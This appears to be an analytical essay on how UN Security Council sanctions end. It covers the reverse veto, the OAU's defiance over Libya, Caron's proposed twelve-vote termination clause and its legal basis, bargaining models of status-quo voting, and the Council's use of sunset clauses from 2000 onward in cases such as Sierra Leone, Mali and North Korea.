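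Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia agreed on the Dayton peace accords on 21 November 1995. The next day the Council adopted Resolution 1021, which set out how the arms embargo would end, by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The embargo would stay fully in force for ninety days after the secretary-general reported that all three had signed the accords. For the next ninety days, states could supply light weapons but not heavy ones. The embargo would then end once the secretary-general had reported on the accords' arms control terms, unless the Council decided otherwise. Galbraith counts this among the few early examples of a "trigger termination", her term for a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The embargo ended in June 1996. A state that wanted to keep it would have needed a new resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed.

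American defiance played little direct part in this outcome. A peace settlement removed the main British and French objection, that more arms would mean more fighting around their troops. The bill in Congress may have helped indirectly. If the United States had left the embargo, Britain and France would probably have withdrawn their peacekeepers. Clinton had promised American troops to cover a withdrawal, so he had a strong reason to get a settlement first.

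### Libya: African states set a deadline

In 1992 the Council demanded that Libya hand over two men accused of the Lockerbie bombing and cooperate with the French investigation into the destruction of UTA flight 772 over Niger. When Libya refused, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which banned flights to and from the country and arms sales to it. In November 1993 the Council voted eleven to none, with four abstentions, for Resolution 883, which added a partial asset freeze and a ban on some oil equipment. Libya could still sell its oil, so these sanctions were much lighter than those on Iraq.

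The Organization of African Unity (OAU), which included nearly every African state, first asked the Council to lift the sanctions in June 1993, as MEES's *OAU Summit Calls For Lifting Of Sanctions Against Libya* (1993) reported. Libya later offered to surrender the two men for trial in a neutral country, but Britain and the United States insisted on a court in Scotland or America.

At a summit in Burkina Faso in June 1998, the OAU went beyond requests and decided that African states would stop complying with both resolutions from September if Britain and the United States had not accepted a neutral-country trial by July, when the sanctions were due for review. They would stop complying immediately where the sanctions interfered with religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies or the OAU's own business, which in practice meant mainly flights. Libya's ambassador sent the Council the text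 of the decision in *Letter dated 10 June 1998* (Dorda, 1998). Several African presidents later flew to Libya.

The OAU claimed that the sanctions violated several articles of the Charter, including Article 27(3), presumably because Britain, France and the United States had voted in a dispute to which they were parties. This was a weak argument, since the duty to abstain does not extend to coercive measures. The OAU also pointed to the losses that the sanctions had caused Libya and other African peoples. This was a better reason for wanting the sanctions lifted, but it did not release any state from its obligations under Article 25.

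The three governments protested. The British minister Tony Lloyd told Parliament that they had called on OAU members to fulfil their obligations under the Charter (Hansard, 1998). Yet on 24 August, a week before the September deadline, Britain and the United States proposed a trial in the Netherlands before a Scottish court. The Council unanimously endorsed the plan three days later in Resolution 1192.

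The OAU's threat probably hastened this concession, but Britain and the United States already had some reason to make it. *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), a post on a blog about the case, says that the OAU's decision and similar ones by the Arab League and other bodies forced the change. The timing supports this, and the concession was the one the OAU had demanded. But the International Court of Justice had also ruled in February 1998 that it could hear Libya's case against the two governments, and some of the victims' families wanted a trial even if it had to be abroad. The OAU mentioned both in its decision.

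### Suspended for more than four years

The Council wrote the suspension into Resolution 1192, so nobody could veto it later. It would take effect as soon as the secretary-general reported that the accused had reached the Netherlands. The *Letter dated 5 April 1999 from the Secretary-General* reported their arrival. The Arab League had wanted a resolution to confirm the suspension, but the Council instead welcomed the news in a presidential statement on 8 April (United Nations, 1999).

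The terms were far better for Libya than those the Council offered Iraq eight months later. Libya's suspension, unlike Iraq's, would not need renewing, and Takeyh (1999) pointed out in *After Lockerbie* that only a new resolution could bring the sanctions back. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and European companies were already competing for Libyan gas contracts. The United States could also veto a permanent end to the sanctions. On 8 June an American official, Martin Indyk, promised that it would do so until Libya had renounced terrorism, accepted responsibility for its officials' actions, paid compensation and cooperated with the trial.

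African members tested this in July 1999, when Namibia submitted a draft to lift the sanctions. The American ambassador, Peter Burleigh, said in IPS's *US Resists Move to Lift UN Sanctions* (1999) that the move was premature, because Libya had to cooperate with the trial and the trial had not begun. Libya also could not pay compensation before a verdict, so there was at least one condition it could not yet meet. Council members settled for another statement promising to lift the sanctions as soon as possible. BBC News' *UN Retains Libya Sanctions* (1999) reported that they praised Libya's "significant progress in compliance".

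The Scottish court convicted one of the two men in January 2001 and acquitted the other. Libya did not accept responsibility for its officials' actions and agree on compensation for the Lockerbie families until August 2003. Lederer (2003) reports the terms in *Security Council vote on Libya sanctions delayed by veto threat*. The first $4 million for each victim, a total of almost $1.1 billion, was due when the UN sanctions ended. Another $4 million depended on the United States lifting its own sanctions, and the last $2 million on its removing Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States had blocked the end of the UN sanctions in 1999, but by August 2003 further delay would hold up payments to American families.

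This arrangement gave France a reason to delay. Its 1999 settlement with Libya over flight 772 had paid about $194,000 per victim. By mid-August France was threatening a veto, and Reuters' *Paris Threatens to Veto Lockerbie Deal* (2003) reported that American officials accused it of hypocrisy for reopening a settlement it had accepted. In 1991 France had asked Libya only for evidence, access to witnesses and permission for Libyan officials to answer the investigating magistrate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Sanctions Imposed on Libya After Terrorist Bombings* (2003). Only Britain and the United States had asked for compensation, for Lockerbie. France threatened a veto to enforce a condition it had added twelve years later, much as the United States had used its veto over Iraq.

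France dropped its threat on 11 September, when the families announced a deal with Libya. Ganley (2003), in *France Lifts Veto Threat After UTA Deal*, reported that it was unclear whether the two sides had agreed on an amount. In January 2004 they settled on $170 million, or $1 million for each victim. This was about five times the earlier sum but a tenth of the maximum for Lockerbie.

The Council lifted the sanctions in Resolution 1506 on 12 September 2003. Russia and Pakistan both voted for the resolution, but neither could have made France vote sooner. After the vote, Russia's ambassador complained that Libya had already met the requirements and that the delay had harmed it. Pakistan's ambassador said that compensation was a matter for other UN bodies, because the Council's job was to maintain peace and security.

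### Who could afford to defy the Council

Britain in 1979 and the United States in 1994 did not risk punishment by the Council, because each could veto it. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect another state. South Africa openly traded with Rhodesia for years, and in May 1973 Britain and the United States vetoed a draft resolution that would have widened the sanctions to restrict some trade with South Africa and the Portuguese colonies. A weak state with no such protector has to worry about losing aid or trade. The OAU's members reduced this danger by acting together, because the Council could hardly impose sanctions on more than fifty countries for letting aircraft fly to Tripoli.

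The OAU also differed in using defiance to bargain. Britain announced in 1979 that it had already stopped applying sanctions, and the United States announced in 1994 that it was about to stop enforcing them, so the Council could offer neither country anything in return for complying. The OAU set a date on which it would stop complying unless a trial was held elsewhere, which Britain and the United States could concede without giving up the trial. Even so, the OAU won only a suspension of the sanctions, and the United States did not change its position when the OAU called again in July 1999 for them to be lifted permanently.

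A defiant state's impact also depends on what the Council has banned. One willing supplier can undo much of an arms embargo, as Iran did in Bosnia, while a ban on buying a country's oil can still work even if a few small buyers ignore it. Disobedience does not settle whether either measure is still in force. Companies and banks in countries that obey must keep refusing business that competitors elsewhere can take, and nobody has the job of deciding when the sanctions are over. The UN sanctions on Iran now have this problem, because Russia and China deny that those sanctions legally exist.

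States also break sanctions that should stay in force. South Africa and Portugal broke the Rhodesian sanctions when nearly every other government thought they were justified, which helped the Smith government survive. A rule that let each state stop complying when it judged a measure to be finished would have suited both countries.

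## Changing the vote needed to end a measure: a 1993 proposal and its arithmetic

Caron wanted the Council, rather than each state, to decide when a measure was over, but he proposed changing the vote needed to end it. Whenever the Council adopted a measure, it would also adopt a "modified voting procedure for future use in terminating the action taken" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, 2015). A resolution imposing sanctions might state, for example, that any twelve of the fifteen members can end paragraphs 3 to 7. A permanent member's no would then count only as one vote against. The ordinary route would stay open, so nine members could still end the sanctions if no permanent member voted against doing so.

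### How the clause would work

The clause has to name the paragraphs it covers, because the Council usually does several things in one resolution. Resolution 687, for example, dealt with Iraq's border with Kuwait, Iraq's liability for war damage and the embargo, and a vote to lift the embargo should not undo the rest.

Caron wanted ending a measure to require more than the usual nine votes. If nine were enough and no member had a veto, the ten elected members could end a measure against the wishes of all five permanent members, who may have supplied the troops or ships. If twelve were needed, at least two permanent members would have to agree. Seven members could keep a measure in force if ending it took nine votes, and four could if it took twelve. Under the present rule, one permanent member can do so alone.

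Authorizations of force are harder to end safely than trade bans because troops may be in the middle of an operation when the vote comes, and Caron wanted extra safeguards for them. One possible safeguard is to delay the end of the authorization so that troops have time to withdraw. But Galbraith points out that states with sixty days left to fight might step up the fighting to reach their goals in time. Requiring more votes to end the authorization avoids this problem, but each extra vote brings the clause closer to the rule it is meant to replace. Requiring all fifteen votes would be worse than the veto, because any elected member could block the ending too.

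### Whether the Council may do this

Caron's legal case relies on the Council's practice of setting end dates for sanctions, which nobody doubts is lawful. An end date already takes away a permanent member's power to keep sanctions in force by itself, so the clause would do nothing new in that respect. And if the Council can make sanctions end on a certain day, it can presumably make them end when a certain event occurs, such as twelve members declaring that they should.

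The other precedent is the UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 to pay victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The same fifteen states sat on the commission's governing council, where most decisions needed nine votes and no state had a veto. The permanent members can therefore agree in advance to be outvoted on important matters, since the commission went on to award tens of billions of dollars. The precedent is imperfect because the governing council was a separate body that carried out a task for the Security Council and had no power to end the Security Council's own measures.

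The obvious objection is that a permanent member can't waive its veto, because a resolution can't override Article 27(3) of the Charter.

The Council's voting rules have changed before without a Charter amendment. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but they established through practice that an abstention does not block a decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counts changes in the Council's voting procedures among nine episodes in which states reformed the UN without amending the Charter. This precedent gives only limited support to Caron's clause, because a permanent member that abstains knows exactly what it is letting through, whereas under the clause it would give up a veto years in advance.

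A better answer is that the arrangement involves no waiver, because the Council decides how long the measure will last when it adopts the original resolution, and every permanent member can veto that text. The later vote of twelve is the event that ends the measure under its own terms. On this reasoning, the twelve members would be safer writing to the secretary-general than holding a formal Council vote, where a permanent member could vote no and insist that it was a veto.

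Danesh Sarooshi, a scholar of UN law, has a more basic objection to handing over this kind of decision. He argues that the founders meant the permanent members to be able to veto a finding that a threat to the peace had ended, as well as a finding that one existed. He therefore thinks the Council can't delegate that judgment to anyone. He accepts that this doesn't fit well with practice, and he questions whether the UN Command in Korea could lawfully conclude the 1953 armistice without going back to the Council.

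Galbraith answers that the power to find that a threat has ended is more modest than the power to find that one exists, because it can only stop extraordinary action, never start it. Even if Sarooshi is right, the Council could still let others end the sanctions, so long as they did not claim to decide whether the threat was over. She also compares the power to end a measure with the power to carry one out, which the Council delegates all the time. A state that can only end a measure has a single action available, whereas a state that carries one out can exceed its mandate in ways nobody foresaw, and she gives the American use of Resolution 678 in 2003 as an example.

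Galbraith does think the Council is legally required to guard against arbitrary use of the power. Caron's clause easily meets this requirement because twelve fairly different governments would have to agree, so the clause would not need to say much about when they may act. A clause giving a single state the same power would need a stricter standard for when that state may act.

The clause is therefore probably lawful, but no court has ruled on anything like it. A permanent member that lost the vote could still insist that the sanctions were in force, and other governments would have to decide whether to accept that claim.

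### Why the Council has not used it

Caron raised the idea with a lawyer at one permanent member's UN mission and got a "quick and dismissive" reaction, according to Opinio Juris. When Galbraith reviewed the Council's practice in 2015, she found a few resolutions that let the secretary-general end sanctions under specific conditions, and the new Iran resolution, which gave a similar power to single states. She found none that gave such a power to a large majority of the Council, and the Council does not seem to have adopted such a clause since.

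A permanent member would dislike being outvoted under such a rule, but the rule could also help it, since each of the five sometimes wants a measure to end. At present, a permanent member with doubts about a proposal can veto it, ask for an end date, or let it pass without one. Galbraith argues that making measures easier to end would make such a member more likely to let the proposal through, and that keen supporters might accept the clause to get the measure adopted. The member with doubts would also have more influence while the measure lasted, because the states running it would want to keep enough votes on their side.

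She expects this bargain to be hardest to reach over military force. Some permanent members, especially the United States, read international law as allowing them to use force without Council approval in a fairly wide range of cases. They might rather go to war without a resolution than with one that a single rival could cancel. A high threshold like Caron's has a better chance of being accepted, because these members might judge the added legitimacy worth a small risk of being outvoted.

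Past cases suggest that a twelve-vote clause would have changed less than one might hope. A draft lifting the Iraq sanctions might have won only four votes in 1999, and the 1993 draft exempting Bosnia from the arms embargo won six, although expected vetoes may have lowered both counts. The clause would have mattered for Libya in September 2003, when thirteen members voted to lift the sanctions while France and the United States abstained. Thirteen votes would have been enough even if France had voted no, so its threat to veto would have had no force.

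### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the voting rule alone can matter. Suppose all fifteen members support a measure at first, but each later becomes ready to end it. The five permanent members become ready in years 2, 3, 4, 6 and 13, and the ten elected members in years 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Because the elected members change, each of their dates applies to a seat rather than a particular government. Assume that members vote against ending the measure until they are ready and for ending it afterward, and that permanent members use their vetoes.

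| Rule for ending the measure | Year it ends | Whose readiness decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, ordinary vote | 13 | The last permanent member |
| Clause with twelve votes, no veto | 7 | The twelfth member |
| Clause with nine votes, no veto | 5 | The ninth member |
| Yearly renewal, vetoes used | 2 | The first permanent member |
| Yearly renewal, reluctant permanent members abstain | 4 | The seventh member |

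The same fifteen governments with the same opinions end the measure in year 2 or year 13, depending on the rule. If the measure is open-ended, nine members are ready to end it by year 5 and fourteen by year 9, but one permanent member keeps it in force for four more years. With yearly renewal, the measure ends in year 2 although fourteen members still want it. If reluctant permanent members abstain instead of vetoing, renewal fails in year 4, when seven members are ready to stop and only eight vote to continue.

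Without a clause, a measure generally ends when the last permanent member is ready to end it, while a measure that needs renewal generally ends when the first one is. But ending an open-ended measure also takes nine votes, so if fewer than nine members are ready when the last permanent member is, the measure continues until the ninth is ready. Renewal takes nine votes too, so it fails once seven of the fifteen members are ready to stop, even if all five permanent members want to continue.

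Under both of these rules, the result depends on the one permanent member with the most extreme view. If the most persistent permanent member held out until year 30, the open-ended measure would last until then. If the least persistent one changed its mind in year 1, renewal would fail that year. The twelve-vote clause would end the measure in year 7 in either case. The exact threshold matters less. In this example, a threshold of ten or eleven votes would end the measure in year 6, thirteen in year 8 and fourteen in year 9.

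The clause makes the result depend on broad opinion in the Council, which can be wrong. If the target has only pretended to comply and the one holdout has noticed, year 13 may be better than year 7.

### When members look ahead

The example treats each member's readiness as fixed. In practice, a government that expects trouble ending a measure may refuse to start it. Economists study this as bargaining in which each decision becomes the default for the next.

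Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that such bargaining can reach complete gridlock even between two players with very similar preferences, if both are patient enough. A working version, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), shows how this happens. In every period, two players choose between two policies, which we can take to be sanctions and no sanctions. Circumstances change at random, and the players' preferences change with them. The existing policy continues unless both players agree to change it.

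Suppose a player gets θ in a period with sanctions and −θ in a period without them, so θ is positive when it wants sanctions. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period. V(on) and V(off) are the values to it of starting the next period with sanctions or without them. It then votes for sanctions only if

θ > (δ / 2) × (V(off) − V(on)).

If today's decision did not affect tomorrow's default, the right-hand side would be zero and the player would vote only on whether it wants sanctions now. But the default matters in every future period when the players disagree. The player that is keener on sanctions therefore votes for them even in some periods when it would rather not have them, and the other votes against them in some periods when it would like them. The players then disagree more often, which makes the default more valuable and gives both a reason to distort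 their votes further.

The effect can be large. In one numerical example with δ at 0.95, both players favour the same policy on average, one clearly (average θ of 1) and the other barely (0.01). They prefer different policies in 34 percent of periods but vote differently in 77 percent.

Dziuda and Loeper extend the model to larger groups, assuming one can always rank the members from most to least in favour of a policy. Only two members then matter: the one whose vote is needed to adopt the policy and the one whose vote is needed to end it. The further apart these two are, the more they distort their votes. Under simple majority rule the same member fills both roles, so the distortion disappears.

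In the Security Council, if there are enough other votes, the permanent member least keen on a measure decides whether it starts, and the keenest decides whether it ends. These two are the furthest apart of the permanent members. Caron's clause would let the twelfth member, instead of the keenest permanent one, decide when the measure ends, which brings the two deciding members closer together. On this model, the least keen permanent member should then be more willing to accept a measure, as Caron and Galbraith expected on less formal grounds.

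In the same model, governments that make a policy hard to repeal in order to protect it can make it less likely to be adopted at all. In another of the 2011 examples, two of three players can adopt a policy, but all three must agree to end it. Under plain majority rule, the policy would be absent 69 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity for repeal would reduce this to 55 percent if the players ignored the future. When they look ahead, with δ at 0.9, the policy is absent 99.96 percent of the time, because the player in the middle hardly ever agrees to a policy it may be unable to undo.

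This is a single example with numbers chosen to make the point. The Council's members were evidently much less cautious than these players, at least in the early 1990s, when they imposed open-ended sanctions on Iraq, Yugoslavia and Libya within two years. The model also leaves out the country under sanctions, whose conduct may depend on whether it expects relief.

Reluctant members can also protect themselves by agreeing only to a measure so clumsy that nobody will want to keep it. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) models two legislators, each with a veto, who choose between doing nothing, adopting a good policy, and adopting a version of it that is always worse for both of them. They may still choose the worse version because it is easier to repeal.

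An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the reluctant legislator would gain 3 from the good policy this year, but there is an even chance that circumstances will change and the legislator will lose 8 from it next year, when the keener legislator would refuse to repeal it. The expected loss is 4, more than the gain, so the reluctant legislator rejects the policy. The inferior version brings a gain of only 2.5 this year, but if circumstances change, even the keener legislator would rather have nothing than keep it. The reluctant legislator would propose repeal, while the keener one would propose the good policy, which the reluctant one would accept because keeping the inferior version would be worse. If each is equally likely to make the proposal, the expected loss falls to 2, and the reluctant legislator agrees to the inferior version.

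Both legislators can end up better off for having the inferior option, because without it they would do nothing. The model predicts that they will choose it mainly when they disagree moderately and circumstances change often. Legislators who disagree very little can count on repealing the better policy together, while those who disagree a lot can't count on repealing even the inferior one.

Austen-Smith and colleagues assume that legislators can't write a deal that depends on circumstances, because there is no neutral party to judge them. The Council has sometimes had one. In 1999, the Libya sanctions were suspended when the secretary-general reported that the two suspects had arrived. When a condition is that easy to check, members don't need to choose a bad measure to be sure they can end it later.

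A sunset clause might be a simpler solution. If every measure expires after one period and the default is always the same, today's vote doesn't affect tomorrow's default, so members can vote on present merits. An earlier working paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), found that such a fixed default makes the players better off in total under fairly mild conditions. The 2011 version, which lets circumstances persist from one period to the next, qualifies this result. Some default that doesn't depend on past votes always does at least as well as letting decisions carry over, but it may have to be different in a crisis than in normal times. A single default for all circumstances can do slightly worse than letting decisions carry over when each phase lasts a long time.

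The result also concerns the players' total welfare, so one of them may still lose by the change and refuse it. And the result covers sunset clauses that apply automatically to every decision, whereas Council members have to agree on each clause separately. A permanent member that expects to be the last supporter of a measure has good reason to resist an end date, and it can veto the resolution if the others insist on one.

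Austen-Smith and colleagues add that sunset clauses force legislators to vote again on fixed dates whether or not anything has changed, while repeal takes work only when somebody wants it. They also report an example in which legislators choose the inferior policy even when a sunset clause would place no burden on them, though they leave a full analysis to later work.

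## Sunset clauses in Security Council sanctions since 2000

The Council never adopted Caron's clause, but in 2000 it began to put end dates on sanctions. France, Russia and China wanted end dates because of Iraq. They had accepted an embargo without one and by the late 1990s could not end it. If the embargo had needed yearly renewal, any one of them could have ended it by vetoing the renewal.

In April 2000 the Council set up a working group to draft general rules on sanctions, but its members could not agree on how long sanctions should last, so the Council decided this separately in each resolution. Between May 2000 and March 2001 it adopted four resolutions that put time limits on new sanctions. In *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, the human rights lawyer Lutz Oette (2002) took these as the end of unlimited sanctions and predicted that the Council would keep using time limits.

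### Ethiopia and Eritrea: an embargo for twelve months

Ethiopia and Eritrea had been fighting over their border, on and off, since May 1998. Heavy fighting resumed in 2000, and on 17 May the Council unanimously banned arms sales to both countries in a five-minute meeting.

Paragraph 16 of *Security Council resolution 1298 (2000)* set the embargo at twelve months. The Council would then decide whether the two governments had stopped fighting, pulled back their forces and returned to peace talks, and on that basis whether to renew the embargo "with the same conditions". If the Council made no decision, the embargo would end.

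Resolution 1298 reversed the position over Iraq, where a permanent member could keep the export ban in force by refusing to recognize compliance. Under the resolution, a permanent member could end the embargo by wrongly refusing to recognize that the fighting was still going on. The words "with the same conditions" also look like a response to Iraq, where the United States and Britain had added demands of their own.

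The embargo could also end early. Under paragraph 17, it would stop immediately if the secretary-general reported "a peaceful definitive settlement of the conflict". This is a trigger termination in Galbraith's sense, and no permanent member could veto it.

Ethiopia and Eritrea agreed a ceasefire in June 2000 and signed a peace agreement in December, but the embargo still ran its full twelve months. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Lifts Arms Embargo on Ethiopia, Eritrea*, the Council noted the settlement in May 2001 and did not extend the embargo, though it warned that it would act if the war resumed. Russia had sold artillery to Ethiopia and combat aircraft to both sides, so it stood to gain when the embargo expired. It did not need its veto, because the peace had removed the reason to extend the embargo.

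### The diamond ban and the debate of July 2000

On 5 July 2000 the Council banned imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, where the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front were selling them to buy weapons. Diamonds certified by the government would be exempt once it had a reliable certification system. Resolution 1306 limited the ban to eighteen months, at France's request according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN Bans S Leone Diamonds* (2000). Fourteen members voted in favour. Mali abstained, mainly because the text named Liberia, a member of the regional group trying to mediate.

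According to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides to Impose Prohibition on Imports of Rough Diamonds* (2000), the American delegate, Nancy Soderberg, said the United States accepted the eighteen-month limit only because the ban was so important. She said governments already found it hard to write sanctions into national law, and that it would be harder if the Council kept lifting and reimposing them. She also argued that a time limit encouraged a target to think it could "outlast the patience of the Council or somehow divide its members". Soderberg called the eighteen months an arbitrary compromise and wanted the ban to last until Sierra Leone's government met benchmarks for controlling the diamond fields.

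The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, understood the unease about sanctions that lasted longer than anyone had intended, but he favoured periodic reviews and opposed time limits. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said time limits made sanctions "more effective and equitable", and China's delegate said sanctions should not be indefinite. Argentina supported limits in principle but would have preferred a longer one. Seven weeks earlier, the United States and the Netherlands had both sponsored the Ethiopia and Eritrea embargo, which had a twelve-month limit, so neither treated time limits as a reason to give up a resolution.

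The Dutch proposal would not have removed the reverse veto, as the sixty-day reviews of the ban on sales to Iraq had already shown. Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a permanent member can refuse to accept that the target has met them unless someone outside the Council makes that judgment.

Soderberg's point about waiting is stronger. The Iraq sanctions had weakened the incentive to comply by offering little hope of relief for doing so. A time limit can also weaken that incentive, by giving a target some hope of relief without complying.

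Oette defended the time limits against these objections. The Council may still renew the sanctions at the end date, and each of the four resolutions provided for an extension. So a target gains from waiting for that date only if it expects the renewal to fail. In 2000 Sierra Leone's rebels had little reason to expect this, because no permanent member supported them. The Council extended the diamond ban twice and let it lapse in June 2003, after the war had ended and the government had regained control of the diamond fields. This was roughly the outcome the United States had wanted its benchmarks to produce.

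Soderberg also said that with time limits on the Libya sanctions, the Lockerbie suspects "would never have been handed over". The sanctions might well have lapsed. They were in force for seven years before the handover, and China, which had abstained when the Council imposed them, could have vetoed any renewal. But Libya gave up the suspects only after Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. If the two governments had needed to renew the sanctions every year, they might have made that concession sooner.

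### The Taliban and Liberia

In December 2000 the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. *Resolution 1333 (2000)* added an arms embargo, a ban on most flights and a freeze on the assets of bin Laden and his associates. These measures would last twelve months, after which the Council would decide whether the Taliban had complied and whether to renew them. If the Taliban complied sooner, the Council "shall terminate" the new measures. Early termination still required a Council decision, which a permanent member could veto, but the veto could keep the measures in force only until the twelve months ended. The time limit did not apply to the sanctions imposed in 1999.

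Russia and the United States both sponsored the resolution, which passed by thirteen votes to none, with China and Malaysia abstaining. The French delegate said at the Security Council's *4251st meeting* (2000) that these were the third time-limited sanctions that year and spoke of "the formation of a new Council doctrine". Malaysia also said that sanctions should have a specific time frame, but it abstained partly because it feared for Afghan civilians and for peace talks. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. The time limit evidently did not win over members with other objections.

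In March 2001 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1343 (2001)*, which banned arms sales for fourteen months to Liberia, whose president, Charles Taylor, was supporting the rebels in Sierra Leone. Bans on Liberian diamonds and on travel by senior officials would start two months later and last twelve months, so that all three bans would come up for renewal together in May 2002.

In the same resolution, the Council ended an older arms embargo on Liberia, imposed in November 1992 during a civil war. It noted that the war had been resolved and that elections had taken place. Those elections were in 1997, more than three years before the embargo ended. No permanent member is known to have insisted on keeping the embargo. An open-ended measure can continue because nobody acts to end it, and an end date also prevents this kind of delay.

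Taylor's government could not escape the new sanctions by waiting for them to expire. In May 2002, the United Nations reported, the Council unanimously extended them for another year because Liberia had not fully complied. In 2003 the Council extended them again and added a ban on timber exports, according to UN News' *Extending sanctions against Liberia, Security Council adds ban on timber exports*. The Council could therefore tighten the sanctions when they came up for renewal, as well as let them end.

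### Whether time limits were here to stay

The first exception came on 16 January 2002, three days before the new Taliban measures were due to expire. The Council unanimously replaced them with a wider set of sanctions on the Taliban, al-Qaida and their associates anywhere in the world. Under the text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Continues Sanctions Against Usama Bin Laden, Al-Qaida Organization, Taliban* (2002), the Council would review the measures after twelve months and then "either allow these measures to continue or decide to improve them". Neither option would end the measures, and SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on the Taliban* describes the arms embargo as open-ended. France, Russia and China had argued for time limits for two years, but they all voted for this text four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

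The Council's later practice was mixed:

| Target | Main resolutions | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaida and the Taliban | 1390 (2002) | None, only reviews |
| Sudan (Darfur) | 1556 (2004), 1591 (2005) | None until March 2023; renewable since then |
| North Korea | 1718 (2006) and later ones | None |
| Libya | 1970 (2011) | None for the arms embargo, travel ban and asset freeze |
| Yemen | 2140 (2014), 2216 (2015) | One year, renewable, for the travel ban and asset freeze; none for the arms embargo on the Houthi rebels |
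| South Sudan | 2206 (2015), 2428 (2018) | About one year, renewable |
| Mali | 2374 (2017) | One year, renewable; lapsed in August 2023 |

Four of these seven regimes began with no end date, and Yemen's has one for only some of its measures. Oette was therefore wrong that the Council had stopped imposing open-ended sanctions, but it did keep using time limits. It also set them for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2003), Ivory Coast (2004), the Central African Republic (2013) and Haiti (2022).

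End dates have been most common in sanctions over civil wars, while the sanctions over terrorism and North Korea's nuclear weapons have none. One likely reason is that the United States and its allies cared more about those two problems and were less willing to risk losing the sanctions. Libya is an exception, since its sanctions concerned a civil conflict but had no end date. The Council imposed them unanimously within days of the uprising in February 2011, and members may have had little time to argue about how long they should last.

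Sudan is the only one of the seven where the Council later added an end date to open-ended sanctions. Its government had asked the Council to lift them, and in March 2023 the Council set them to expire in September 2024 unless renewed. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. War broke out between Sudan's army and a rival force in April 2023, and the Council renewed the sanctions in September 2024.

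### Mali: one veto ends the sanctions

Mali's own government asked for sanctions in 2017, against people who were undermining a peace agreement with armed groups in the north. The Council approved travel bans and asset freezes for a year at a time, and eventually listed eight people. Soldiers seized power in 2020 and later brought in fighters from Wagner, a Russian military company. In August 2023 the UN experts monitoring the sanctions accused Mali's army and its foreign partners, presumably Wagner, of using violence against women to spread terror. The military government asked the Council to end the sanctions.

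On 30 August France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing the sanctions and the expert panel for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the draft and China abstained. Russia's own draft would have kept the sanctions for one final year but closed the panel at once. Only Russia voted for it, while Japan voted against and the other thirteen members abstained. The sanctions expired the next day.

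Judging by its draft, Russia objected more to the investigators than to the sanctions. The other members could have kept the sanctions for another year by giving up the panel, but they refused. If the sanctions had been open-ended, the same dispute would have ended the panel but left the sanctions in force.

The case partly confirms the American warning of 2000. Mali's rulers needed only one friendly permanent member, and did not have to meet the Council's conditions or win over most of its members. But the sanctions had mainly targeted people connected with the armed groups, so the veto helped the rulers chiefly by ending outside scrutiny of their army.

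Other renewal disputes have ended in a bargain. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a British draft to renew the Yemen sanctions because the draft criticized Iran over missiles used by the Houthis. The Council then unanimously adopted a Russian text that renewed the sanctions without the criticism. Britain wanted the sanctions more than the criticism, so the threat of expiry gave Russia control over the wording.

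### North Korea: the monitors expire, the sanctions remain

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and kept tightening them until December 2017. They cover most of North Korea's exports and much of its fuel supply. None of the main bans has an end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them from 2009 needed a new mandate every year.

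On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of that mandate. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, as it often does when Russia casts a lone veto. Security Council Report finds the same pattern on Mali and Yemen. The panel closed at the end of April. By then the United States and its allies were accusing Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, and in its final days the panel reported that debris from a strike on Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

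Russia had said it would support the panel if the Council made the sanctions subject to yearly renewal. Russia or China could then have ended them by vetoing a renewal, and the United States would not agree. Russia and China had already tried to loosen the sanctions through a new resolution. In December 2019 they circulated a draft that would have lifted bans on North Korean exports of seafood, textiles and statues and let North Koreans keep working abroad. They circulated a revised version in 2021, but neither draft came to a vote. The United States would very probably have vetoed either one, though it is doubtful that either would have received the nine votes it needed.

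The sanctions' supporters can't tighten them either. In May 2022, after North Korea tested long-range missiles, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have done so. The main sanctions have therefore stayed much as they were in December 2017.

Opponents of an open-ended measure can block only the parts that need renewal, which tend to include the monitoring. Russia and China blocked the Iran expert panel in this way in September 2026. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own team to report on violations by North Korea, but it works outside the UN and has no Council mandate.

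If the North Korea sanctions had needed yearly renewal from the start, Russia could have ended them in 2024 while North Korea was still building nuclear weapons. A sunset clause lets a single permanent member end a measure by vetoing its renewal, rather than keep it in force by vetoing its repeal. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the measure's supporters or opponents are right about the target, which the Council can't know when it writes the clause.

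### South Sudan: renewal with no votes to spare

Time-limited sanctions can also fail without a veto if seven of the fifteen members withhold their votes. The sanctions on South Sudan have repeatedly come within one vote of failing this way. The Council added an arms embargo to them in July 2018 by nine votes to none, with six abstentions. The United Nations' *With 9 Members Voting in Favour, 6 Abstaining, Security Council Extends Sanctions* (2025) records the same result for the renewal of May 2025.

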